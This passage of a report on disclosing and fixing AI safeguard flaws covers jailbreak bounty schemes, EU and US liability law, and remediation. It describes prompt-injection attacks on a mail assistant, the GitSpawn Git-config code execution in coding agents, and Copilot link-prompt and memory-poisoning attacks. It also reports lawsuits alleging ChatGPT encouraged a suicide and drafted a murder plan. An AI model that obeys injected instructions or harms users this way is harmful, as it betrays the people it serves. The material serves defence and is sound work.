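*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post from September 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how well ordinary vulnerability disclosure suits AI safeguards. It considers how to run both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the post builds partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents.

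Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises three of the NCSC's principles. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should look for weaknesses internally and deal with those it finds before inviting outsiders. This saves both sides from wasting time on known problems. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each conversation its own identifier and a share button. That would have helped Barton-Cooper, who had to send screenshots to an email address.

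The two agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left several questions open, including how public a programme should be, how companies should handle attacks that work on several models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is being used.

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed answers to most of these questions. Besides public criteria and appeals, they want each developer to keep its reporting channels open all year and to accept jailbreaks across many kinds of serious harm. Secrecy agreements would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could tell governments and other affected companies at once, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Developers would regularly exchange jailbreak data and defences. The Frontier Model Forum,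 an industry body, already has an agreement that lets its members do this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much members use the agreement.

In the longer term, they would hand much of this to an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who the finders are, grade reports by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how often each model fails and how quickly its developer fixes it.

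For jailbreaks that work on several models, a single embargo would work better than a separate agreement with each company. The clearing house would also have given Amazon somewhere to take its finding besides Anthropic and the White House. The main new risk is theft, because the clearing house would hold working jailbreaks, some still unfixed, for many of the most capable models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose secure hosting for shared data but don't say who would check it.

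No such body exists yet. A finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models should therefore read each programme's secrecy terms before applying, and warn the other companies before signing anything that might forbid doing so.

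## What the law says about defects and foreseeable misuse

Vendors decide by their own rules whether to accept a report. If a flaw harms someone, a court may have to decide under different rules whether the product was defective or the user misused it. In the European Union, new legislation on defective products covers software from December 2026. In the United States, plaintiffs are asking courts to apply older product liability law to chatbots.

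### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's first rules on defective products, which date from 1985. It applies to products that first reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, because the law treats a substantially modified product as new. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification, so an assistant launched in 2025 could later come under the new directive.

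Under the directive, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the company was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product even when it runs on the company's own servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

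Several arguments that vendors use against reports have a counterpart in the directive.

| Company's argument | Rule |
|---|---|
| The customer misused the product | Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances" (Article 7, recital 31) |
| An attacker caused the damage | The attacker's part doesn't reduce the company's liability for a defect (Article 13(1)) |
| The customer was careless | A court may reduce or refuse compensation (Article 13(2)) |
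| The defect appeared after the launch | This is no defence if the defect comes from software, or from missing safety updates, within the manufacturer's control (Article 11(2)) |
| Nobody could have known | This is a defence only if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect (Article 11(1)(e)) |
| The terms of service exclude liability | Such terms have no effect on an injured person's claim (Article 15) |

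The directive's examples of foreseeable misuse are a machine operator losing concentration and the ordinary behaviour of children. A customer who clicks through the hundredth approval screen of the day without reading it resembles that operator. Someone who spends an evening talking a model into writing ransomware does not. The directive's rules on obvious malfunctions also limit foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "the assistant may make mistakes" would not be enough by itself.

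A vulnerability can make a product defective, for instance if the product doesn't meet security requirements that affect safety. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one can't escape liability by pointing out that the product was safe when first sold. The manufacturer has a better argument if it issued the update and the owner never installed it, though that argument is rarely available for a hosted assistant.

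If a company builds another company's defective component into its product, the injured person can claim the whole sum from either company. In the mail-assistant case, these could be the integrator and the model's provider. The provider has a defence if the defect is attributable to the integrator's design, such as the decision to let the assistant act without asking. The customer doesn't have to wait while the companies dispute their shares.

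### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim on their own. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) contrasts these rules with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses money.

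The mail assistant's leak therefore falls outside the directive, however well the finder has proved it. The directive expressly distinguishes leaks from the destruction of data. The customer would have to rely on other law, such as the right to compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If the hidden text instead made the assistant delete the customer's family photographs and no backup existed, the customer could claim the cost of restoring them under the directive, unless they also used the files for work.

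Wrong answers are a harder case because the directive treats an AI system as a product, but not information. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that incorrect health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper defective. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller, the pharmacy could argue that the dose is only information. The patient could answer that software that recommends dangerous doses is unsafe. The patient has the better argument if the error resulted from a fault in how the system works, but the directive's text doesn't settle the point.

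An earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for harms the product rules don't cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI product. Lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

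### Proving a defect nobody outside can see

A customer who sues over an AI product has the same difficulty as a finder, because the evidence is on the company's servers. Under the European Parliament and Council's directive, a claimant who has presented enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

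The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The directive gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain them. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

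A careful vulnerability report could help at both stages. The finder's 40 trials would help make a claim about the mail assistant plausible, and the message identifiers would let the court identify which logs to ask for.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Product Liability Directive concerns compensation after harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), requires manufacturers to keep products secure and to tell the authorities about attacks.

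The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report on those is due within a month. Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and, in all but exceptional cases, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time.

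The Act's reporting deadline doesn't start to run without reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, so a finder's harmless proof of concept isn't enough. If the finder has seen signs of a real attack, such as the same hidden text in a stranger's email, they should state this in the first lines of the report. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer complaint or a press article can trigger the deadline, as can the manufacturer's own monitoring.

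The duty covers products that the manufacturer no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the duty isn't retroactive. A manufacturer that knew before 11 September that a vulnerability was being exploited doesn't have to report that exploitation, but one that knew only of the vulnerability must report any exploitation it discovers later.

Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must have and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure and give an address for reports. Before then, a company without a reporting channel is not breaking this part of the law. Manufacturers will also have to tell the maintainer of a component about vulnerabilities they find in it, unless they can confirm that the maintainer already knows. Piao and colleagues had recommended something similar to integrators.

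Whether the Act covers an AI product depends largely on where the software runs. Under non-binding Commission guidance from July 2026, an app that people install is a product, but a service they use only through a browser usually isn't. DLA Piper (2026) points out that other EU security laws, such as NIS2, already deal with hosted services. The Product Liability Directive makes no such distinction, so it and the Act cover different sets of AI products.

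| AI product | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot used only in a browser | Covered | Usually outside |
| Installed app that relies on the same company's cloud model | Covered | Covers the app, and the cloud processing if the app needs it for one of its functions |
| Installed app that relies on another company's hosted model | Covered, and both companies may be liable | Covers the app, whose maker must assess the risks of the hosted model |
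| Open-source tool supplied outside any commercial activity | Outside | Largely outside |

The entry on another company's model follows a March 2026 draft of the guidance, in which the European Commission said that manufacturers should treat ready-made hosted services much like components. The mail assistant in the finder's report runs on a website, so the integrator probably has no reporting duty under the Act. The integrator probably would have one if it sold the assistant as a phone app.

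Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, observe that companies previously shared vulnerabilities with authorities mostly by choice, and expect the new duty to increase the pressure to fix them. That seems likely for vulnerabilities under attack, but the duty does little for a finder who reports a danger that no attacker has yet exploited.

The EU's AI Act also requires some providers to protect their AI against attack and report serious incidents. Both duties have applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to make them resistant to manipulation by outsiders and normally report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, which may happen through an outside report. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission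 proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like these and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A finder who wants to rely on them should first check which date now applies.

### Design defects, warnings and misuse in American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and two kinds of claim matter for AI products. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to the changed-product comparison for the mail assistant, in which the harm disappeared once the assistant could read only one message. A *failure to warn* exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

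California, where several AI companies have their headquarters, gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the harm, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A company can argue in its defence that the user misused the product. In California, this defeats the whole claim only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Less extreme carelessness by the injured person reduces the compensation. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service doesn't make that use unforeseeable, and may even be evidence that the company had thought of it.

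A chatbot company can also argue that it supplies speech or a service, not a product. Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against it to proceed if they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations. The case later settled without a verdict on whether the design was defective.

### Raine v. OpenAI

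The best-known test of the misuse defence concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for design defects, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods, and that nobody intervened even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

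In its answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other defences, that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing safeguards, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that he had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

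"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of those words to defend. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to talk of suicide and had built systems to detect it, so it expected some users to raise the subject. It can more easily dispute causation, or argue that its safeguards were reasonable even though they failed. A jury could also find that both the product's design and the user's conduct contributed to the harm.

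No court had ruled on OpenAI's defence by the end of 2025, so the pleading shows only what the company argued and doesn't establish that the law accepts it. It is worth checking the San Francisco court's docket for later rulings before citing the case.

Many similar claims have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company that same week. These are allegations, and their number doesn't show that any of them is right.

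Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a different situation, in which the user is the alleged wrongdoer. The lawsuit it covers alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for her to murder him. Even if she bears most of the blame, a court could ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen such a request and stopped it.

### Regulators and the Grok images

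Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Elon Musk, whose company xAI built Grok, said that people who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X also promised to act against the accounts involved.

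Several authorities investigated the companies anyway. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect people from illegal content. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later and soon ordered it to stop creating and distributing such images. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

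These authorities treated the user's offence and the company's safeguards as separate matters, each with its own rules, though opening an investigation isn't a finding that a company broke the law. In mid-January X announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. If such limits were practical in January, X would have to explain why they weren't practical when it released the feature.

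### When a report becomes evidence

Suppose the integrator receives the mail-assistant report in November 2026 and never reads it. In March an attacker uses hidden text to make the assistant delete a customer's photographs. In a negligence claim, the customer has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable care. The dated report would be strong evidence that the company knew, provided the danger described in it was similar enough to what happened. A judge could well decide that it was, because the finder had written that the assistant obeys instructions in strangers' emails. If the report had mentioned only the wording of one attack, the company could more easily argue that it had no warning of this one.

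The report would not prove the rest of the claim. The company could still challenge the trials, deny that the same weakness caused the loss, or show that it had taken reasonable precautions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of such evidence may keep companies from acknowledging jailbreak reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point to SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026 and withdrew its support after public criticism, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. This shows that AI companies take liability seriously, but not that any of them has ignored a report because of it.

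Not responding to a report is a weak legal strategy. The finder has a copy of the report and proof that it arrived. Even the automated reply that Barton-Cooper got from xAI was a record of receipt. Under American negligence law, a company can also be liable for risks it should have known about, so it gains little by not reading reports. If it ignores a clear warning and the predicted harm follows, a jury may regard that as worse than ignorance, and in California conscious disregard for people's safety can lead to punitive damages.

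Ignoring a report protects a company even less in the EU, where liability for a defective product doesn't depend on what the company knew. The company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but that defence is judged against the best knowledge accessible to anyone. A published report can defeat it even if the company never opened the report.

Companies may also worry that repairing a flaw amounts to admitting it. Under the EU directive, supplying an update doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective. American federal courts don't allow evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence or a defect, though they may admit it for other purposes. California's state courts do allow it in strict liability cases, so the worry has some basis there. Even in California, leaving the flaw in place exposes the company to claims from everyone the flaw harms afterwards.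 Acknowledging a report carries much less risk, because a company that replies "We received your report on 12 November and are investigating" admits only that it received the report.

### A vendor's verdict and a court's

A vendor can accept a bug before anyone has suffered harm, because it decides by its own criteria whether the behaviour is worth fixing or paying for. A court decides whether a particular person is entitled to compensation, and needs proof of damage and its cause. The integrator could therefore rate the mail leak as critical, pay the finder and obtain a CVE number, and the customer would still have no claim under the Product Liability Directive because the harm was a loss of privacy. Conversely, if someone reported that a chatbot handles talk of suicide badly, most security bounties would reject the report as a content problem, yet OpenAI is defending lawsuits over that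 behaviour.

Closing a report as "expected behaviour" therefore does not establish that the product is safe in law, and the triager should record the reasons for closing it with that in mind. A finder gains little by calling a product "defective" or a company "negligent" in a report. A court decides those questions, and the words may lead the company to send the report to its lawyers before an engineer has read it. The date, steps, results and the broken promise on the help page are more useful to the engineer, and would also be the most useful parts of the report in court.

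## Fixing the cause and checking the fix

Once the integrator accepts the mail-assistant report, its engineers need a fix that stops both the demonstrated attack and attacks nobody has tried yet. The order of the work matters because customers stay exposed until somebody acts, but a hurried fix can block the demonstrated attack before anyone understands why it worked.

### From a confirmed report to the choice of a fix

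An engineer first repeats the finder's steps on the version the finder used. The finder saw a leak in 70 per cent of trials. At that rate, five trials without a leak would happen about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵). An engineer who sees no leak in five trials should therefore look for a difference in the settings before doubting the report. The engineer should also keep the working test and a copy of the vulnerable version, because the later checks depend on both.

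Next, the integrator stops any harm that may be happening now. It can switch off automatic sending and remote images the same day, even though the finder's trials showed that neither is the root cause. It can also search its logs for cases where the assistant summarised an email and private text then went straight to that email's sender. If it finds any, the vulnerability has become an incident and the integrator needs to warn customers.

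Once the leak is stopped, the engineers can test the finder's explanation in a way the finder couldn't, because they can see the exact text the product gave the model. They separate the stranger's email from the customer's request in that text, then repeat both the image attack and the false payment deadline. If both fail, the finder was probably right that the product mixes instructions with data, but if only one fails, the explanation is incomplete.

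The engineers then look for variants. They can list every way a stranger's text reaches the model and every way data can leave, and test each pair. Three entries (message body, attachment, calendar invitation) and three exits (sent mail, loaded picture, followed link) make nine pairs, and the finder tested only two of them. The false deadline needs no exit, so it adds one test for each entry.

### What each kind of fix closes and costs

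The results of these tests help the integrator choose which layer of the product to change.

| Fix | What it closes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported text | The finder's exact message | Any rewording | Very little |
| Train a filter | Messages that resemble known attacks | Attacks unlike the examples in its training | False alarms on ordinary mail, and another model to maintain |
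| Retrain the model | Part of its tendency to obey strangers | A lower success rate that is seldom zero | Slow and expensive, may change other behaviour, and usually needs the provider |
| Remove a permission | Every attack that needs the permission | Attacks that use a different permission or none | Customers lose a feature |
| Ask the user | Actions that the user would recognise as wrong | Vague requests, and requests that users approve by habit | Interruptions |
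| Separate untrusted data from actions | Attacks in which a stranger's text chooses or redirects an action | False statements that the user reads and believes | A redesign, and some tasks need consent or stop working |

Blocking, filtering and retraining reduce how often the assistant follows a stranger's instructions, while permissions, consent and separation limit the damage when it does. Filters that catch almost every known attack generally do much worse against attackers who can see what gets blocked and try again. A filter is still useful as a stopgap, or as one layer among several, if the integrator can tolerate the false alarms. False alarms also increased when Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5.

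Removing a permission is the quickest dependable fix, but it stops only attacks that need that permission, so it would not stop the false deadline. EchoLeak took two rounds of repair, which suggests that closing individual gaps can also take longer than a vendor expects.

The integrator could separate data from actions by dividing the assistant in two. One model would read the stranger's email and write the summary, with no access to other mail and no ability to do anything else. A second model would act on the customer's requests without ever seeing the stranger's text. Ordinary code would display the summary as plain text, with no pictures or links. The hidden instructions could still spoil the summary, but they could not reach the mailbox.

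*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible version called CaMeL. A model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and documents. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. A rule could forbid sending text from a private message to an address that a stranger supplied. In a standard test for agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence.

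The missing tasks show the limits of this approach. A customer may want to tell the assistant, "Do what Maria asks in her email." The email then has to influence what happens next, so the system must either refuse or ask the customer to approve each step. Separation also doesn't stop a stranger from lying. For the false payment deadline, the integrator could label every claim in a summary with the sender's address, so the customer at least knows who made it.

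A sensible plan for the mail assistant is to leave both sending and remote images off until the divided version is ready. The integrator can then restore sending and have the assistant ask for consent whenever the recipient is new.

### GitSpawn: eight flaws in seven coding agents

When vendors fix only one route to a flaw at a time, the same flaw can keep reappearing for years. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), Manifold Security published eight flaws on 1 September, which it called GitSpawn, that affected seven coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build.

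These agents run Git in the background to learn which files in a folder have changed. Git reads settings stored inside the folder, and some of those settings specify a program for Git to run. One of them, core.fsmonitor, is meant to speed up the search for changed files. If an attacker prepared the folder, Git runs the attacker's program with the developer's permissions. The program runs outside the agent's sandbox and no approval screen appears, because the agent's own code called Git. The language model isn't involved, so better training would not have prevented this.

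The attack is limited because Git's ordinary clone command doesn't copy these settings, so the folder has to arrive some other way, such as in a zip file or on a shared drive. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies often receive a client's old site this way.

*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) traces the danger back to Visual Studio Code, where Microsoft fixed the same flaw in 2021 by preventing the editor from running Git commands until the user had trusted the folder. In March 2022 the researcher Justin Steven published an explanation of the problem and a list of other programs that ran Git when a user opened a folder. Git's maintainers regarded the settings as features and had no plans to change them.

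Anthropic had already repaired Claude Code several times. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) records a flaw from September 2025 in which an email address in the folder's Git settings could run a command before the user had agreed to trust the folder. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Nizry, a researcher at the software company Sonar, later read a log of what Claude Code did before the trust screen appeared and recognised a Git command from Sonar's earlier work on other code editors. Version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, no longer ran that command before the user agreed, but it still ran five others, one of which could start an attacker's program through a different setting. Anthropic had fixed that too by mid-December, in version 2.0.71.

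Manifold then found the original start-up behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026. Anthropic fixed it by version 2.1.196. In July Manifold reported another route, through Claude Code's cloud review command and a setting it did not name. According to paddo, Anthropic had added this command after the 2025 repairs, and those repairs did not protect it.

grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reproduces most of Manifold's record of the vendors' replies, and paddo adds details on Cursor, Grok Build and Hermes. Manifold sent its reports between 26 June and 20 July.

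| Product | Vendor's reply | Status on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Duplicate of another report from the same day | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | OpenAI published three CVE records | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command-line version) |
| Cursor | Duplicate | Fixed |
| goose | Acknowledged | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
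| Qwen Code | Alibaba accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Duplicate of a report that xAI had closed as "informative" | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No assessment after six contacts through five channels | Open in 0.21.0 |

By paddo's count, five of the eight reports were marked as duplicates. The label means only that the vendor already knew of something similar. grith treats it as a sign that the vendor read a report and then didn't fix the flaw, but the table doesn't support this as a general rule, since Anthropic fixed the start-up flaw within days and Cursor fixed its flaw too. xAI, however, had closed the earlier Grok Build report as needing no action, so the second report probably joined a case that nobody was working on. Before marking a report as a duplicate, a triager should run both finders' demonstrations, because the new one may use a route that the planned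 fix doesn't cover.

The status of the cloud review route remained unclear after publication. On 9 September grith found that newer versions of Claude Code contained instructions to blank core.fsmonitor whenever they call Git. This is good evidence that the start-up flaw was addressed, but little evidence about the review command, which Manifold had attacked through a different setting. Digital Matters advised users to install version 2.1.265 or later but still described one route as unresolved.

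### What a shared explanation would have changed

Vendors judged very similar flaws very differently. OpenAI's three records cover three Git settings. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) gives one of them a severity of 9.8 out of 10, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) gives another 7.3, although in both cases the user opens a prepared folder and the attacker's program runs with that user's permissions. xAI had put the earlier Grok Build report in a category that normally means no security impact. With a common description of the cause, the people who rated these reports would at least have been assessing the same thing.

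OpenAI's wording comes close to such a description. Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* states that Codex gathered information about a folder without first disabling the setting. An engineer can turn this into a general rule that a program must not run Git in a folder the user hasn't trusted unless it disables every setting that can name another program. Because the rule covers all Git commands, an engineer who applied it to Claude Code in November 2025 would have reviewed the five remaining commands along with the one Sonar had reported.

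The rule would also have helped with the choice of layer. paddo criticises Anthropic for removing dangerous settings from each call to Git, because every new feature that calls Git then needs the same treatment. Waiting until the user trusts the folder, as Visual Studio Code does, protects even against settings the engineers don't know about. But it gives no protection once the user has trusted the folder, and an agent that runs unattended has no user to ask. It is safer to do both and send every Git call through one shared piece of code, so that developers don't have to remember to protect each new feature.

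Without a clear account of the cause, people can also recommend the wrong remedy. grith, which sells software for confining coding agents, ran a harmless version of the attack under three configurations. The attack worked with Git's normal settings. It also worked with a safeguard from 2022 that commentators often recommend, because Git introduced that safeguard for a different case, a repository hidden inside another one. The attack failed only in the third configuration, which blanked core.fsmonitor.

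A shared explanation might not have prevented GitSpawn. Steven's account had been public for four years, and all seven agents still had the flaw. Nizry's reading of the log shows that finders made better use of the old knowledge than vendors did. The clearest missed opportunity was in Claude Code, where the flaw returned even though Anthropic had understood it well enough to fix it once. An automatic test that opened a prepared folder before every release would have caught it.

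### Whether Reprompt and CoSnitch share a cause

Varonis reported two one-click attacks on Copilot Personal that look alike. In the first, described in *Reprompt* (2026), the victim clicked a link containing a prompt, and Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Copilot had a safeguard to keep private data out of requests to outside servers, but it checked only the first request. When the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice, the second request went through unchanged.

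Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws that Microsoft fixed on 18 August. A prompt in a link could again run by itself, this time through an undocumented option in the address. The prompt could collect data from the victim's connected email and file accounts and send it out when Copilot fetched a web page. Separately, when the victim asked for a summary of a web page, text hidden in it could plant an instruction in Copilot's permanent memory. The researchers learned of the option from Copilot's explanation of why such an attack was supposedly impossible. They then built the link and confirmed that it worked.

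| Part of the attack | Reprompt | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A prompt in a link runs without confirmation | The same, with an undocumented option |
| Exit | Copilot requests a web address that contains private data | The same |
| Distinct weakness | The safeguard covered only the first request | A web page could write to permanent memory |

Varonis says that both attacks, and a third called SearchLeak in the business version of Copilot, share a pattern in which the victim only has to click a legitimate-looking link. It does not claim that they have the same root cause, but its descriptions suggest that the first two attacks share two conditions. Copilot gives a link its user's authority, and it can put private data into an outgoing request. Requiring the user to press a key before a prompt from a link runs should stop the one-click form of both attacks. It would not stop a web page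 from writing to Copilot's memory, which uses a different entry point and needs its own fix.

Microsoft (2026) classes CoSnitch as command injection, and The Next Web reports the same category for SearchLeak. But that category is broad enough to include faults that have little in common, so it doesn't show whether the two share a root cause.

Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, according to The Next Web, and CoSnitch in December. Microsoft therefore had both reports when it patched Reprompt in January 2026, so CoSnitch was not a new attack found by studying that patch. The CoSnitch flaws stayed open for another seven months.

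That delay could mean the January repair was too narrow, or the remaining flaws were harder to fix. In the Reprompt account, a prompt in a link runs immediately, whereas in the CoSnitch account the same kind of link only fills in the text box unless the undocumented option is present. Microsoft may have switched off automatic running in between and overlooked a second way to switch it on. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft hasn't revealed how it fixed CoSnitch, so this is a guess.

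Varonis advises vendors to treat text in links as untrusted and to apply safeguards to repeated and follow-up requests as well as the first. In CoSnitch, an instruction planted in Copilot's memory stays until somebody deletes it, even if the user changes their password. Varonis found no sign of real attacks, but a vendor with a flaw of this kind should look for planted instructions before it closes the case.

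### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the integrator has repaired the mail assistant and repeats the finder's attack 60 times without a leak. The flaw could still be there at a lower rate. If the true leak rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 clean trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that the result still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

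(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So 60 clean trials still allow a true rate of about 5 per cent. The finder's Wilson interval would give a slightly higher limit of 6 per cent, because it allows for error in both directions and this calculation only has to find an upper limit. To find the number of clean trials, n, that excludes a given rate, the engineer solves the same equation for n:

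n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Leak rate to exclude | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A handy approximation is three divided by the number of clean trials, which gives 5 per cent for 60 trials and 1 per cent for 300.

Even a 1 per cent leak rate would give an attacker who emails 100 customers a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. If a single leak occurs during the retest, the attack still works and the case stays open.

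Clean trials are evidence of a fix only if the test could have detected a leak. paddo checked Claude Code's start-up repair by preparing a folder whose setting would write a line to a file, then opening the folder with a newer version of the agent. The file stayed empty. When paddo ran Git directly in the same folder, the line appeared, which ruled out a mistake in the prepared folder. The mail-assistant engineers can check their test by running it on the saved vulnerable version, which should still leak about 70 per cent of the time.

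The engineers must also check ordinary use, since an assistant that refuses to summarise anything would pass every leak test. By the same arithmetic, a repaired assistant that handles 60 normal emails correctly could still be failing on up to 5 per cent of such emails.

### Testing more than the reported attack

The limit of 1 per cent after 299 clean trials applies only to the message the engineers tested. If the integrator had blocked only the finder's wording, it could run 299 or even 3,000 trials with that wording and see no leak. The retest therefore needs two kinds of variation.

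*Reworded variants* keep the attack's structure but change its language. The hidden text might be polite, urgent, in French, or written as a note from a colleague. If these succeed while the original fails, the repair depends on the wording. *Structurally different variants* change a step of the attack, for example by putting the instruction in a calendar invitation, sending the data out through a link, or trying to plant a false deadline instead of leaking data. If these succeed, the repair has blocked one route without fixing the underlying cause. In the Git cases, changing the attacker's command would have been a rewording, but finders kept succeeding with structural changes, such as using a different setting or a different feature of the agent.

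Spreading the trials over many variants makes the result more general but less precise for each one. If the engineers run 30 variants ten times each and see no leak, the 300 clean trials exclude an average rate of 1 per cent across the variants. For any single variant, ten clean trials exclude only rates above 26 per cent. A variant that works one time in ten would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of producing no leak in its ten trials. The average is a poor guide to the danger because an attacker can try many versions and keep the best. A better plan is to try many variants a few times each, then run several hundred trials on those that come closest to working, such as messages the assistant obeyed without leaking anything.

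The people who build the fix should not see all the variants in advance, because they may then adjust it, perhaps unintentionally, to handle that particular set. A colleague can hold back a third of the variants for the final test, and the finder may be willing to supply new ones.

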